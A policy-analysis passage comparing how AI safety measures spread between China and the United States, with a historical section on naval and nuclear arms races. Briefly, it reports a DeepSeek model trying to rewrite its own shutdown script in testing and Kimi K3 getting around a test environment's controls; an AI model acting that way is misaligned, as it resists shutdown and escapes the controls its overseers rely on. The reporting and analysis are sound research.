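Two months earlier, on July 17, Xi had told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Chinese officials usually mean by this that people should be able to watch, interrupt and correct each system, which a fast-moving industry can in principle manage. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Amodei's position sounds similar to Xi's, but he doubts that anyone can govern AI at the present speed.

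The gap between China's position and American calls to slow down may be narrowing. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, and TC260's worry about self-improving AI supports that view. If the committee is right that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, sandboxes and warning systems will not be enough. The Chinese documents haven't resolved that tension. Wang doubts that either government is ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

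China's institutional answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai during the July conference. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. TC260 wants it to help countries align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. In an October article for the Guangming Daily, Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, suggests two first tasks for its members. They could recognize each other's safety tests, so that a model would not need retesting in every country, and help poorer countries build on open models.

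Both would be useful, and the second also brings customers to Chinese developers, but neither limits what the strongest labs may build. Xue leaves the most sensitive questions to direct talks between the great powers or to small groups of countries, so even a supporter doesn't expect the organization to settle how fast the United States and China should go. Beijing has also backed a framework led by the United Nations, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026). China would help write the rules in either forum, whereas American executives wrote the September proposal and left China to accept or refuse it.

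### Domestic balance or American pressure?

Beijing may be balancing control and speed in its AI policy, as it would have to do even without a rival. It may instead be responding to American pressure by hurrying its companies along and presenting itself as the responsible power.

The timing supports the first reading. The committee had published earlier versions of the framework in September 2024 and September 2025, and it released Framework 3.0 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes. That was two days after Amodei's essay, too little time to write a reply of roughly 130 pages in two languages. Chen's essay came out one day after Amodei's and was almost certainly finished before his appeared.

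Domestic pressures also explain much of what the rules contain. More than 500 million people in China use AI products, by Chen's figures, so a government that fears rumours and unrest would want to control those products whatever Washington did. The October guidelines on jobs call for a way to assess the employment risks of adopting AI and for more help for workers who have to change jobs (Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026)). There is also pressure to move quickly. Nearly half of the uses of AI under the "AI Plus" plan have never got beyond the pilot stage, Yicai reports, and local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent. Officials facing these problems would probably have created sandboxes even without a rival.

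China also has to worry about accidents with its own AI models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

American influence is clearest in China's concern about hacking. Chen named American models as the threat, and TC260 warned that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of power in cyberspace. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the internet regulator, called AI-driven attacks a key variable for national security in a September speech that the Economic Daily reported. All three were responding to what American companies had built. Chinese safety rules that respond to American safety rules are much harder to find, as are rules that Beijing loosened in 2026 because Washington had loosened its own.

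American accidents may also have influenced China's November plans. The news site Ifeng partly attributes the plans to the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer, but this is its interpretation, not a reason the planning ministry gave. Chinese regulators can learn from American accidents without trusting Americans, so this is an easier route to stricter rules than a slowdown that requires each side to trust the other.

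Domestic causes therefore explain most of the timing and form of the rules, while American models explain why hacking has become a much higher priority. American pressure was probably the biggest factor in what Beijing refused to do. Chinese leaders might have declined to slow down even without the chip controls, since they want AI for economic growth and were only months behind. But the controls, and an essay in favor of more of them, gave Beijing a strong reason to treat the safety argument as a trick.

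## How safety measures pass from one country to the other

Beijing rejected the American proposal to slow down, but Chinese companies and researchers have adopted many Western safety practices. A safety measure can spread between rivals in four ways. One side may copy a rule because it seems useful. Both sides may respond to the same shock. A company may adopt foreign standards to build its reputation and win customers abroad. And a country may protect itself against its rival's systems, whatever it thinks of the rival's rules.

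| First step | Later step | Gap | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a company safety framework (September 2023) | Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes a framework for frontier risks (July 2025) | 22 months | Copying |
| 16 companies sign safety commitments in Seoul (May 2024) | 17 Chinese companies sign a pledge (December 2024) | 7 months | Copied wording, partly for reputation |
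| California regulates companion chatbots (October 2025) | China publishes draft rules for them (December 2025) | 11 weeks | Similar trouble at home |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Washington orders hacking tests (June); a Chinese ministry's research centre starts a safety benchmark (July) | 2 and 3 months | The tests answer a shock; the benchmark is a coincidence |

### Company safety frameworks

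A frontier safety framework is a developer's written plan for what to do if its models become dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies promised to test models during training and before and after release, and set conditions under which they would halt development or deployment. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had a framework, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

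The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its version with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. This version covers seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception by the model. In each area, a "yellow line" is an early warning and a "red line" marks an unacceptable danger. A developer whose model crosses a red line is supposed to suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory then tested recent frontier models and found that none crossed a red line.

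This counts as a slow reaction under the four checks. The design is too similar to the Western frameworks to be a coincidence, and no Chinese law required anything like it. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, used to be an affiliate of an AI governance centre at Oxford, which also makes copying likely. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a wider trend of Chinese developers and researchers adapting measures pioneered abroad.

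The Shanghai framework doesn't fit tit-for-tat. It came out six months after Washington repealed President Biden's AI order in January 2025. A Chinese institute that copied Washington's last move would have lost interest in safety frameworks by then. American companies had kept their own frameworks, so there was still something to copy. A measure that spreads because it is useful doesn't depend on the rival's good behaviour, which makes it sturdier than a bargain, but it also gives neither side any leverage over the other.

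The Shanghai laboratory can't bind the companies that build China's leading models, so it matters more that DeepSeek published a risk policy of its own on December 3, 2026. The policy refers to red lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will approve a model's online service and the release of its weights separately, and before releasing weights it will test the model without the filters that protect the online service, because users who download a model don't get those filters. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies to each area of risk:

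- **L1.** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek may release the weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2.** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. It needs further analysis, strict safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee with at least seven members.
- **L3.** The model matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek will release the weights only if tests show a comfortable margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

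These thresholds depend on what DeepSeek's competitors have released. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of hacking, the best closed model that customers can use scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 70. DeepSeek's model belongs in L2. If another company first releases the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs no committee. If the American companies had instead kept everything above 70 for internal use, DeepSeek's model would be in L3. DeepSeek's rule would therefore get stricter when American companies hold models back and looser when they release them, which is a form of tit-for-tat, though probably an accidental one. DeepSeek probably chose this design because a model adds little danger if attackers can already download a stronger one. That is sensible for a single release, but a series of companies following the same rule could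 raise the danger a long way in small steps.

A week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without filters and 12 percent with them. DeepSeek is unlikely to have set up a committee and written the policy in response within a week. The reporter, Liu, compares the policy with recent American decisions, including a pause in training at OpenAI and Anthropic's postponement of its next training run from November to January. In the reports on the policy, DeepSeek itself gives its open releases as the reason for the rules, though it may have had others.

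### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The organizers had approached Chinese companies too, but only Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed. In December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments at home. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two texts, which share some wording. Both sets of companies promise to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can do, and to create safety teams.

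The pledge passes the checks on timing and fit but does badly on the stated reason, because its sponsors presented it as a purely Chinese initiative. Singer has a good explanation: a policy idea lasts longer in China if officials can trace it to Chinese roots, so Beijing often launches a domestic version before it joins an international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration of Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park.

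The pledge also had a domestic cause. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that China's most important political meeting of 2024 had made oversight of AI safety a national priority, ranking it with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. That explains why an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wanted a pledge that year, but not why the pledge reads so much like the one from Seoul. China probably had domestic reasons for the pledge, but its wording was probably a reaction to the international summit in Seoul, more than to the United States.

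The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed one. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* contains no such promise. It has more on data security and open-source models, and its signatories also undertake to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. Singer suspects that such red lines looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. If so, the Chinese signatories adopted the less demanding promises and left out the one that might have stopped a release. DeepSeek signed in December 2024 and published its policy with red lines two years later.

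Companies hoping for foreign customers had little to gain from a pledge in Chinese. A better example of competition for reputation came in February 2025, when the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul commitments, days before the next summit in Paris (MLex (2025)). MiniMax sells apps abroad, so it had an obvious reason to want to be listed beside Google and Microsoft.

The Chinese government may have a similar motive. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged. Lu argues that showing concern helps to win over foreign governments and buyers now that the models are close to the frontier. This is plausible, but the models have also become more dangerous, so the leaders may be concerned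 for that reason, and they would say much the same to foreigners either way.

### Companion chatbots

In October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots, which play a friend or lover, after several teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Eleven weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that required a similar reminder after two hours. The final version banned virtual partners for minors and eased some burdens on companies, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

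The two governments most likely responded in parallel to the same product, and the short gap between them is a coincidence, although the timing and similarity of their rules alone would suggest copying. The Chinese regulator had probably started on a detailed draft before California's governor signed anything, and the Chinese ban on virtual partners has no counterpart in the Californian law. China also has its own tradition of protecting children from screens, and has limited minors to about three hours of online games a week since 2021. Neither side is known to have cited the other's rules as a reason for its own.

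A rule can also spread through companies with foreign customers, without any official in the other country deciding to copy it. California's law covers anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state, including Chinese companies. A developer with users in both California and China has to satisfy both sets of rules, and may find it cheaper to build one product that does.

### Mythos Preview

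When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, most of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company also withheld their details. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* likens the model's effect to that of Chernobyl, which led to international rules for reporting nuclear accidents.

In Washington, the result was the June order on voluntary hacking tests, which came about two months later. Several experts in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues) connect the order with Mythos. One of them, Matt Petit, says that on the surface it mirrors measures China had already taken. Both governments now want to see models before the public does, but this similarity is weak evidence of copying. The order rules out compulsory licensing, the core of the Chinese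 system, and its immediate cause was an American model.

The shock was worse for Beijing because the dangerous model belonged to its rival. Chinese officials resented being refused access and feared that the model could serve as an offensive weapon, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which cites Bloomberg. The minister of state security included Mythos in his September list of risks but did not claim that anyone had used it against China (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Countries that are not rivals of the United States were worried too. Singapore's cybersecurity agency, for example, wrote to every operator of critical infrastructure about hacking by AI. China would therefore probably have responded in some of the same ways even if a friendly country had built the model.

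Chinese testing is harder to connect with Mythos. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that on July 13 a research centre under the industry ministry invited companies to help build a safety benchmark. The centre's stated reason was that existing frameworks no longer met complex needs and industry wanted a standard way to show compliance. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, but not a model's ability to hack. The invitation does look like a response to Mythos because it came three months later, and the article presents it as part of a worldwide tightening.

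The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, like the 2024 standard for Chinese chatbots, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The same research centre helped draft a later version, according to a translation by CSET. So the new benchmark is almost certainly a better way to test for the risks on the old list, and its appearance after Mythos is a coincidence.

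Other Chinese tests do cover hacking, but they began before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Mythos can't have prompted them. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, published security tests of models that write code (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). It added frontier risks to its own benchmark on February 10, 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). Mythos may have made this work more urgent.

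The most likely Chinese copy of a safety measure taken with Mythos came from a company, Z.ai. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. Anthropic had introduced the same arrangement four months earlier, and Chinese readers knew the reasoning behind it. A commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* explained that disclosing a threat prompts people to defend themselves, while releasing the capability itself could set off a disaster.

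After only two weeks, Z.ai had no control over how people used GLM-5.3. The company had also trained the model specifically to find flaws, and the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on one test of that skill. A country that wants protection from a rival's hacking model needs a strong model of its own to find the flaws first, so self-protection spreads capabilities along with safety measures.

### Concordia AI's figures

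Concordia AI publishes the most regular figures on Chinese work on frontier safety. In the six months before May 2024, Chinese researchers produced nearly 15 technical papers a month (*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024)). *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke 2026) reports that monthly output rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. In the year before Concordia's 2026 report, though, only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any of their releases.

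The growth in Chinese safety papers shows that the interest in AI safety is real. It is weaker evidence of how much of the field's effort goes into safety, because Chinese AI research overall has been growing too. It also doesn't show that American work caused the growth.

Concordia also tests models itself and combines measures of their dangerous abilities and safeguards into a risk index. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the highest index on record rose over a year by 31 percent for hacking, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The index stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, it spiked and then fell in some areas, as one would expect if Chinese developers were adopting safeguards that American developers already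 had.

By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. That summer, its risk indices rose severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI). Safeguards against misuse may spread more easily because they resemble the content filters that Chinese companies already have to build. There are fewer measures against loss of control to copy, because nobody knows how to prevent it reliably.

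Concordia, the source of these figures, is an interested party because it helped write the framework that DeepSeek cites and it tests DeepSeek's models. That is no reason to doubt its numbers, several of which are unflattering to Chinese companies. But a good part of the visible spread of safety measures depends on this one small organisation, and the spread might slow down a lot if Concordia lost its access to either side.

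### What blocks the spread

The two countries want different things from AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines Chinese standards that took effect that November. Some of the tests check whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, or Taiwan's democratization as a blow to national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge to test for safety contributed to these standards. A Chinese company can therefore meet its officials' understanding of that pledge with work that an American safety researcher would call censorship.

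In the unofficial meetings that Geopolitechs describes, the Chinese participants mostly discussed chip restrictions, registration, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to talk about catastrophes and models that deceive people. Some Chinese experts asked why a country without a basic national AI law should lead the conversation. CAICT's November 2025 report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

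*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which obscures part of this disagreement. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates it as "safety/security". "Controllable" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS points out in DigiChina's discussion that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xi's July speech contained his first known mention of loss of control in AI specifically, but she is not sure that he meant what Western researchers mean by it.

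American officials have meanwhile brought their vocabulary closer to China's. They removed "safety" from the name of their testing institute in June 2025, and the international network of such institutes dropped the word in December. China Focus associates "safety" with a danger that both countries share and "security" with an advantage to be won. If so, the two governments now understand each other's terms better but have less reason to help each other.

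The Chinese government suspects that the United States uses safety to hold China back, as its response to Amodei's essay showed. That suspicion extends to joint tests, which some Chinese experts fear would let American agencies collect intelligence on Chinese companies.

The suspicion has some basis, because a matching Chinese delay would help protect the American lead, as Geopolitechs points out. Washington also has a less selfish reason to want Chinese controls, since criminals denied access to a dangerous American model could turn to an equally strong Chinese one. An official in Beijing can't easily tell which reason lies behind an American request. This probably helps explain why none of the Chinese steps in the table is known to have followed a request from Washington. They instead followed examples set by British diplomats, American companies and independent researchers.

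Americans worry about sharing too much of their safety work, because a method of testing for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes sharing only what helps safety far more than capability. His example is a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which he would want even an adversary to have. So far safety ideas have mostly travelled to China, but Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from China's experience with registration and testing without copying its censorship.

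Finally, many promises never lead to published results. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks launched with some fanfare and found little sign that anyone was still updating them. CAICT's first benchmark included questions about a model's "appeal for power" and hostility to humanity, but its May 2025 update covered only hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Western companies do better, but still not well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that xAI and Z.ai had begun to reveal more about how they assess risks, but that disclosures across the industry still fell short.

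Unless the results of safety measures are public, neither country can tell whether the other is being careful, so even a sincere measure gives the rival no reason to respond. CAICT promised to publicize the results of the tests it planned for June and July 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. DeepSeek will record its reasons for releasing a model's weights before it releases any model in the most capable tier, but only internally, so American officials can't read them.

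## Past arms races and the evidence for action and reaction

People who call the contest over AI an arms race usually have in mind the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914 and the one between the United States and the Soviet Union to build nuclear missiles. Historians can now compare what each side believed about the other with what the other was doing. The rivals often reacted to each other, though sometimes only years later, and sometimes to weapons that didn't exist.

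| First step | Answer | Delay | What the answering side believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain plans HMS Dreadnought (early 1905) | Germany decides to match it (autumn 1905) | Under a year | Roughly correct |
| Germany raises its building rate (March 1908) and promises two contracts early (autumn) | Britain approves eight dreadnoughts (1909) | About a year | Germany might have 17 by 1912; it had 10 |
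| The Soviet Union tests a long-range missile (August 1957) | The US speeds up its own missiles (1958 to 1961) | 1 to 4 years | The Soviets could have 500 by 1961 or 1962; in 1961 they had a handful |
| The Soviet Union builds missile defences around Moscow (1960s) | The US puts several warheads on each missile (from 1970) | Over 5 years | The defences might spread across the country; they didn't |
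| The US deploys multiple warheads (1970) | The Soviet Union does the same (mid-1970s) | About 5 years | Correct |

### Dreadnoughts

One naval yearbook rated HMS Dreadnought, launched in February 1906, as the equal of two or three ordinary battleships. The ship therefore made Britain's large existing fleet less valuable and let Germany compete from a nearly equal position. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, had been working since 1898 towards a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, strong enough to make Britain treat Germany as an equal. His attaché reported the British plans early in 1905, and by autumn Tirpitz had decided to match them. A 1908 law raised the German building rate from three large ships a year to four.

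Britain took much longer to react to Germany. France and Russia shaped British naval planning until well after 1906, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalled that the British had thought Germany lacked the money, technology and experience to build a first-class fleet. As late as December 1907, the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, proposed building fewer large ships.

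Britain then overestimated how many ships Germany would build. In October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin confirmed a newspaper report that the German navy had promised two ships of its 1909 programme to shipyards about six months early. The yard at Danzig turned away Trevor Dawson, a manager at the arms company Vickers, but he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw a keel that should not have been there yet. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912, against 18 for Britain, but now thought Germany was likely to have 17 and could have 21.

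The Admiralty asked for six new ships, its opponents in the cabinet offered four, and the government ended up with eight. According to a question recorded in Hansard (1911), the prime minister justified the last four on the grounds that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts instead of 13. Britain therefore added one ship for each of four extra German ships, none of which had appeared by the date in question, when Germany had only ten dreadnoughts.

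Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that reports of Germany starting ships early were true, although some historians have dismissed the scare as gossip from arms dealers. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised the contracts early, but said that he had wanted a better price and that one shipyard had begun work early to avoid dismissing workers. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Its intelligence chief thought Germany could complete them in little more than two years, but German yards took 36 to 40 months. British officers had toured Germany's excellent shipyards and gun factories, but knew little about the German navy's cumbersome procurement or the combine that delivered armour plate late.

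In terms of the four checks, the Admiralty mistook a step with domestic causes for a hostile acceleration. It had distrusted H. H. Mulliner, whose company made naval guns and stood to gain from a scare, and looked for confirmation elsewhere. Careful sourcing didn't prevent the mistake, because the Admiralty drew the wrong inference from accurate facts.

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who had taken charge of the British navy in 1911, announced that Britain would build two ships for each one that Germany added to its programme. He also proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would drop five ships for 1913 if Germany dropped its three. This offer to match German restraint needed no treaty. On numbers alone Germany would have gained, because the holiday would have stopped the British lead from growing by two ships.

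Churchill made the offer three times by October 1913, and Germany turned it down. Maurer (2014) explains that Tirpitz saw it as an attack on his life's work and feared it would strengthen his critics in parliament and put shipyard workers out of a job. The German government also wanted a political agreement with Britain before it would limit its fleet. The race slackened anyway, because Germany couldn't pay for both a great fleet and a bigger army. In 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26.

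### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies had to guess how many missiles the Soviets would build. In August 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 100 by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest figures.

American satellites began to return usable photographs in August 1960. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. By September, with better coverage of the suspected sites, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about six at most, while the United States already had several dozen.

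The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by exaggerating his programme, as the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter points out in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). The bluff won him some prestige and helped bring about a large American build-up. Alarm over the missile gap also helped the Democrats who hoped to become president in 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, which says that John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend.

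*National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) argues that American analysts could have learned the limits of Soviet industry by looking more closely at an earlier false alarm about Soviet bombers. In the early 1960s, the Kremlin thought that about 200 intercontinental missiles would be enough to deter an attack.

Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in early 1961, before the agencies corrected their estimate, and the correction didn't reverse the build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That was far fewer than the Air Force wanted, but reportedly about as few as he thought Congress would accept.

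The Soviet Union then expanded its force from about 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964–65 to 570 in mid-1967 and roughly 1,500 in 1972. The American force had stopped growing at 1,054 in 1967. A delayed reaction to Kennedy's build-up could explain the Soviet increase to about the American level. It doesn't easily explain the next 450 or so missiles, though Soviet planners also had China, Britain and France to think about.

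### Missile defence and multiple warheads

Defences can set off a race as well. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build missile interceptors around Moscow and, elsewhere, an anti-aircraft system that some American analysts also took for a missile defence. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House aide, summarized the intelligence on these systems in a December 1965 memorandum, which is included in the State Department's official history of the period. He saw no realistic threat to the United States, but added that "this isn't to say you shouldn't still be scared".

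The United States answered with multiple warheads, which let one missile attack several targets and exhaust the defender's interceptors. At a summit in June 1967, McNamara also tried to stop the race in defences by explaining to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why such defences were dangerous. National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

McNamara made the argument in public on September 18, in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), where he described an "action-reaction phenomenon". The University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* records his claim that the Soviet Union would respond to a heavy American defence by adding enough missiles to cancel it out. In private, he had estimated that this would cost each side $30 billion to $40 billion and leave neither safer. He also admitted that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it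 had known Soviet plans better in 1961.

Yet the same speech announced a thin American missile defence, supposedly against China. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the American mainland until about 1981, so the defence was not a late reaction to one. Domestic politics played a large part. The military chiefs and leading senators wanted a defence, and a presidential election was a year away. Others saw the defence as something to trade. An expert at the RAND Corporation told Time's *Defense* that the United States had been "missing a card" in its dealings with Moscow.

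In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two missile defense sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and two years later they cut this to one site each. This removed the main public reason for putting multiple warheads on missiles, which was to overwhelm such defenses, but the United States kept deploying them. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each, for a total of about 6,600 warheads. The Soviet defenses around Moscow had 64 interceptors. Such a disproportionate response suggests another motive, and American planners did also want to hit more targets.

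The United States had developed missiles with multiple warheads to defeat a Soviet missile defence, which the treaty then made unimportant. A companion agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads, so the Soviet Union could copy the technology, and did. Large Soviet missiles with many warheads then made Americans fear for their own missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) attributes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to this fear, and doubts that the Soviet Union could have exploited the supposed weakness.

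### Did the United States over-react?

Critics of American policy drew a general rule from such cases. Washington, they said, always overestimates its rival, builds too much and so forces the rival to build. Wohlstetter tested the first step by comparing 51 official American forecasts, made between 1962 and 1971, with what the Soviet Union had actually deployed by 1972 or earlier:

| Weapon | Forecasts | Middle of the forecast range too high | Top of the range too high | Average middle forecast, as a share of the actual number |
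|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

The midpoint of the range in American forecasts was too high in only two of 51 cases. Wohlstetter also found that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen steeply from its 1956–61 level while the Soviet force grew. In the missile gap, American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles but underestimated the number of shorter-range ones, and by 1963 the two errors roughly offset each other. The analysts had guessed that Soviet leaders would aim first at America rather than at Europe, their actual first target.

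These results disprove the claim that Washington always overestimates, but not the weaker claim that it sometimes reacts to forces that don't exist. The 51 forecasts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only four kinds of weapon in one decade, and a single surprise, the Soviet build-up after 1965, made many of them wrong at once. The decade began just after the missile gap had embarrassed those who gave high estimates. Wohlstetter also counted missiles and bombers rather than warheads, which the United States was preparing to multiply.

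A country can also underestimate its rival's buildup and still plan its own forces for a larger one than it predicts. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara reported that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles faster than the intelligence agencies had predicted, but still within the "higher than expected" case on which he had based the American programme.

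Wohlstetter's best point is that a high estimate of the threat does not always lead to a build-up. A large threat can discourage a response by making it look hopeless, which was McNamara's main argument against a heavy missile defence. Cost also limits the spiral. Wohlstetter mocks a 1958 study in which the Soviet Union needed at least 50,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West then needed half a million to destroy the Soviet missiles. At the prices of the time, half a million missiles would have cost more than a year of American GDP.

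National Institute for Public Policy (2021) attacks the action-reaction account partly because opponents of new American nuclear weapons rely on it. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. But he thought the popular belief in a race was not unreasonable, since each superpower followed the other's programmes almost desperately. A government can follow a rival's programmes that closely and still build weapons mostly for its own reasons.

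### Budgets, routines and reciprocity

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, using the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. These rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, with yearly increases of about £6, £10, £24 and £50 million. The increases lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against total spending, as the equations predict for two similar alliances. The line's slope is about 0.73.

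There are only four points, however, and the line doesn't prove that the alliances were reacting to each other. The total would have followed the same line if each alliance had ignored the other and its yearly increase had been 0.73 times the amount by which its own spending exceeded some ordinary level.

Researchers who later fitted the equations to American and Soviet budgets mostly found weak or unstable reactions. The equations fit India and Pakistan better. Bad data may partly explain the American and Soviet results. The Soviet Union published no credible military budget, so the Central Intelligence Agency estimated what its forces would have cost at American prices. When Congress raised American soldiers' pay, the estimate of Soviet spending also rose, which could look like a Soviet reaction in a statistical test. Timing is also a problem, because a test that compares one country's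 budget with its rival's budget from the year before will miss reactions that come much later or in advance. The United States took years to respond to the Moscow defences, and it responded to Chinese missiles more than a decade before they appeared.

The main alternative to reaction as an explanation for arms races is domestic routine. Military services defend their share of the budget, arms factories need orders, and a ministry usually asks for what it got last year plus a little more. Two countries that set military spending this way would both build steadily without paying much attention to each other. During the Anglo-German naval race, shipbuilders in both countries had allies in parliament and the press, and navy leagues made the fleet a matter of national pride, so even a government that wanted to stop building would have met resistance.

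Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, criticized earlier attempts to separate reciprocity from routine for measurement errors and for leaving out China. They used news reports to identify what the three governments did to each other, such as visits, threats and agreements, and scored each act by how friendly or hostile it was. They then used statistical models to estimate whether one country's conduct follows another's recent conduct, after allowing for the first country's own habits.

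The book *Three-Way Street* finds reciprocity among Washington, Moscow and Beijing between 1948 and 1989. Relations improved "two steps forward, one step back", which suggests that a cooperative gesture can work even if the first response is disappointing.

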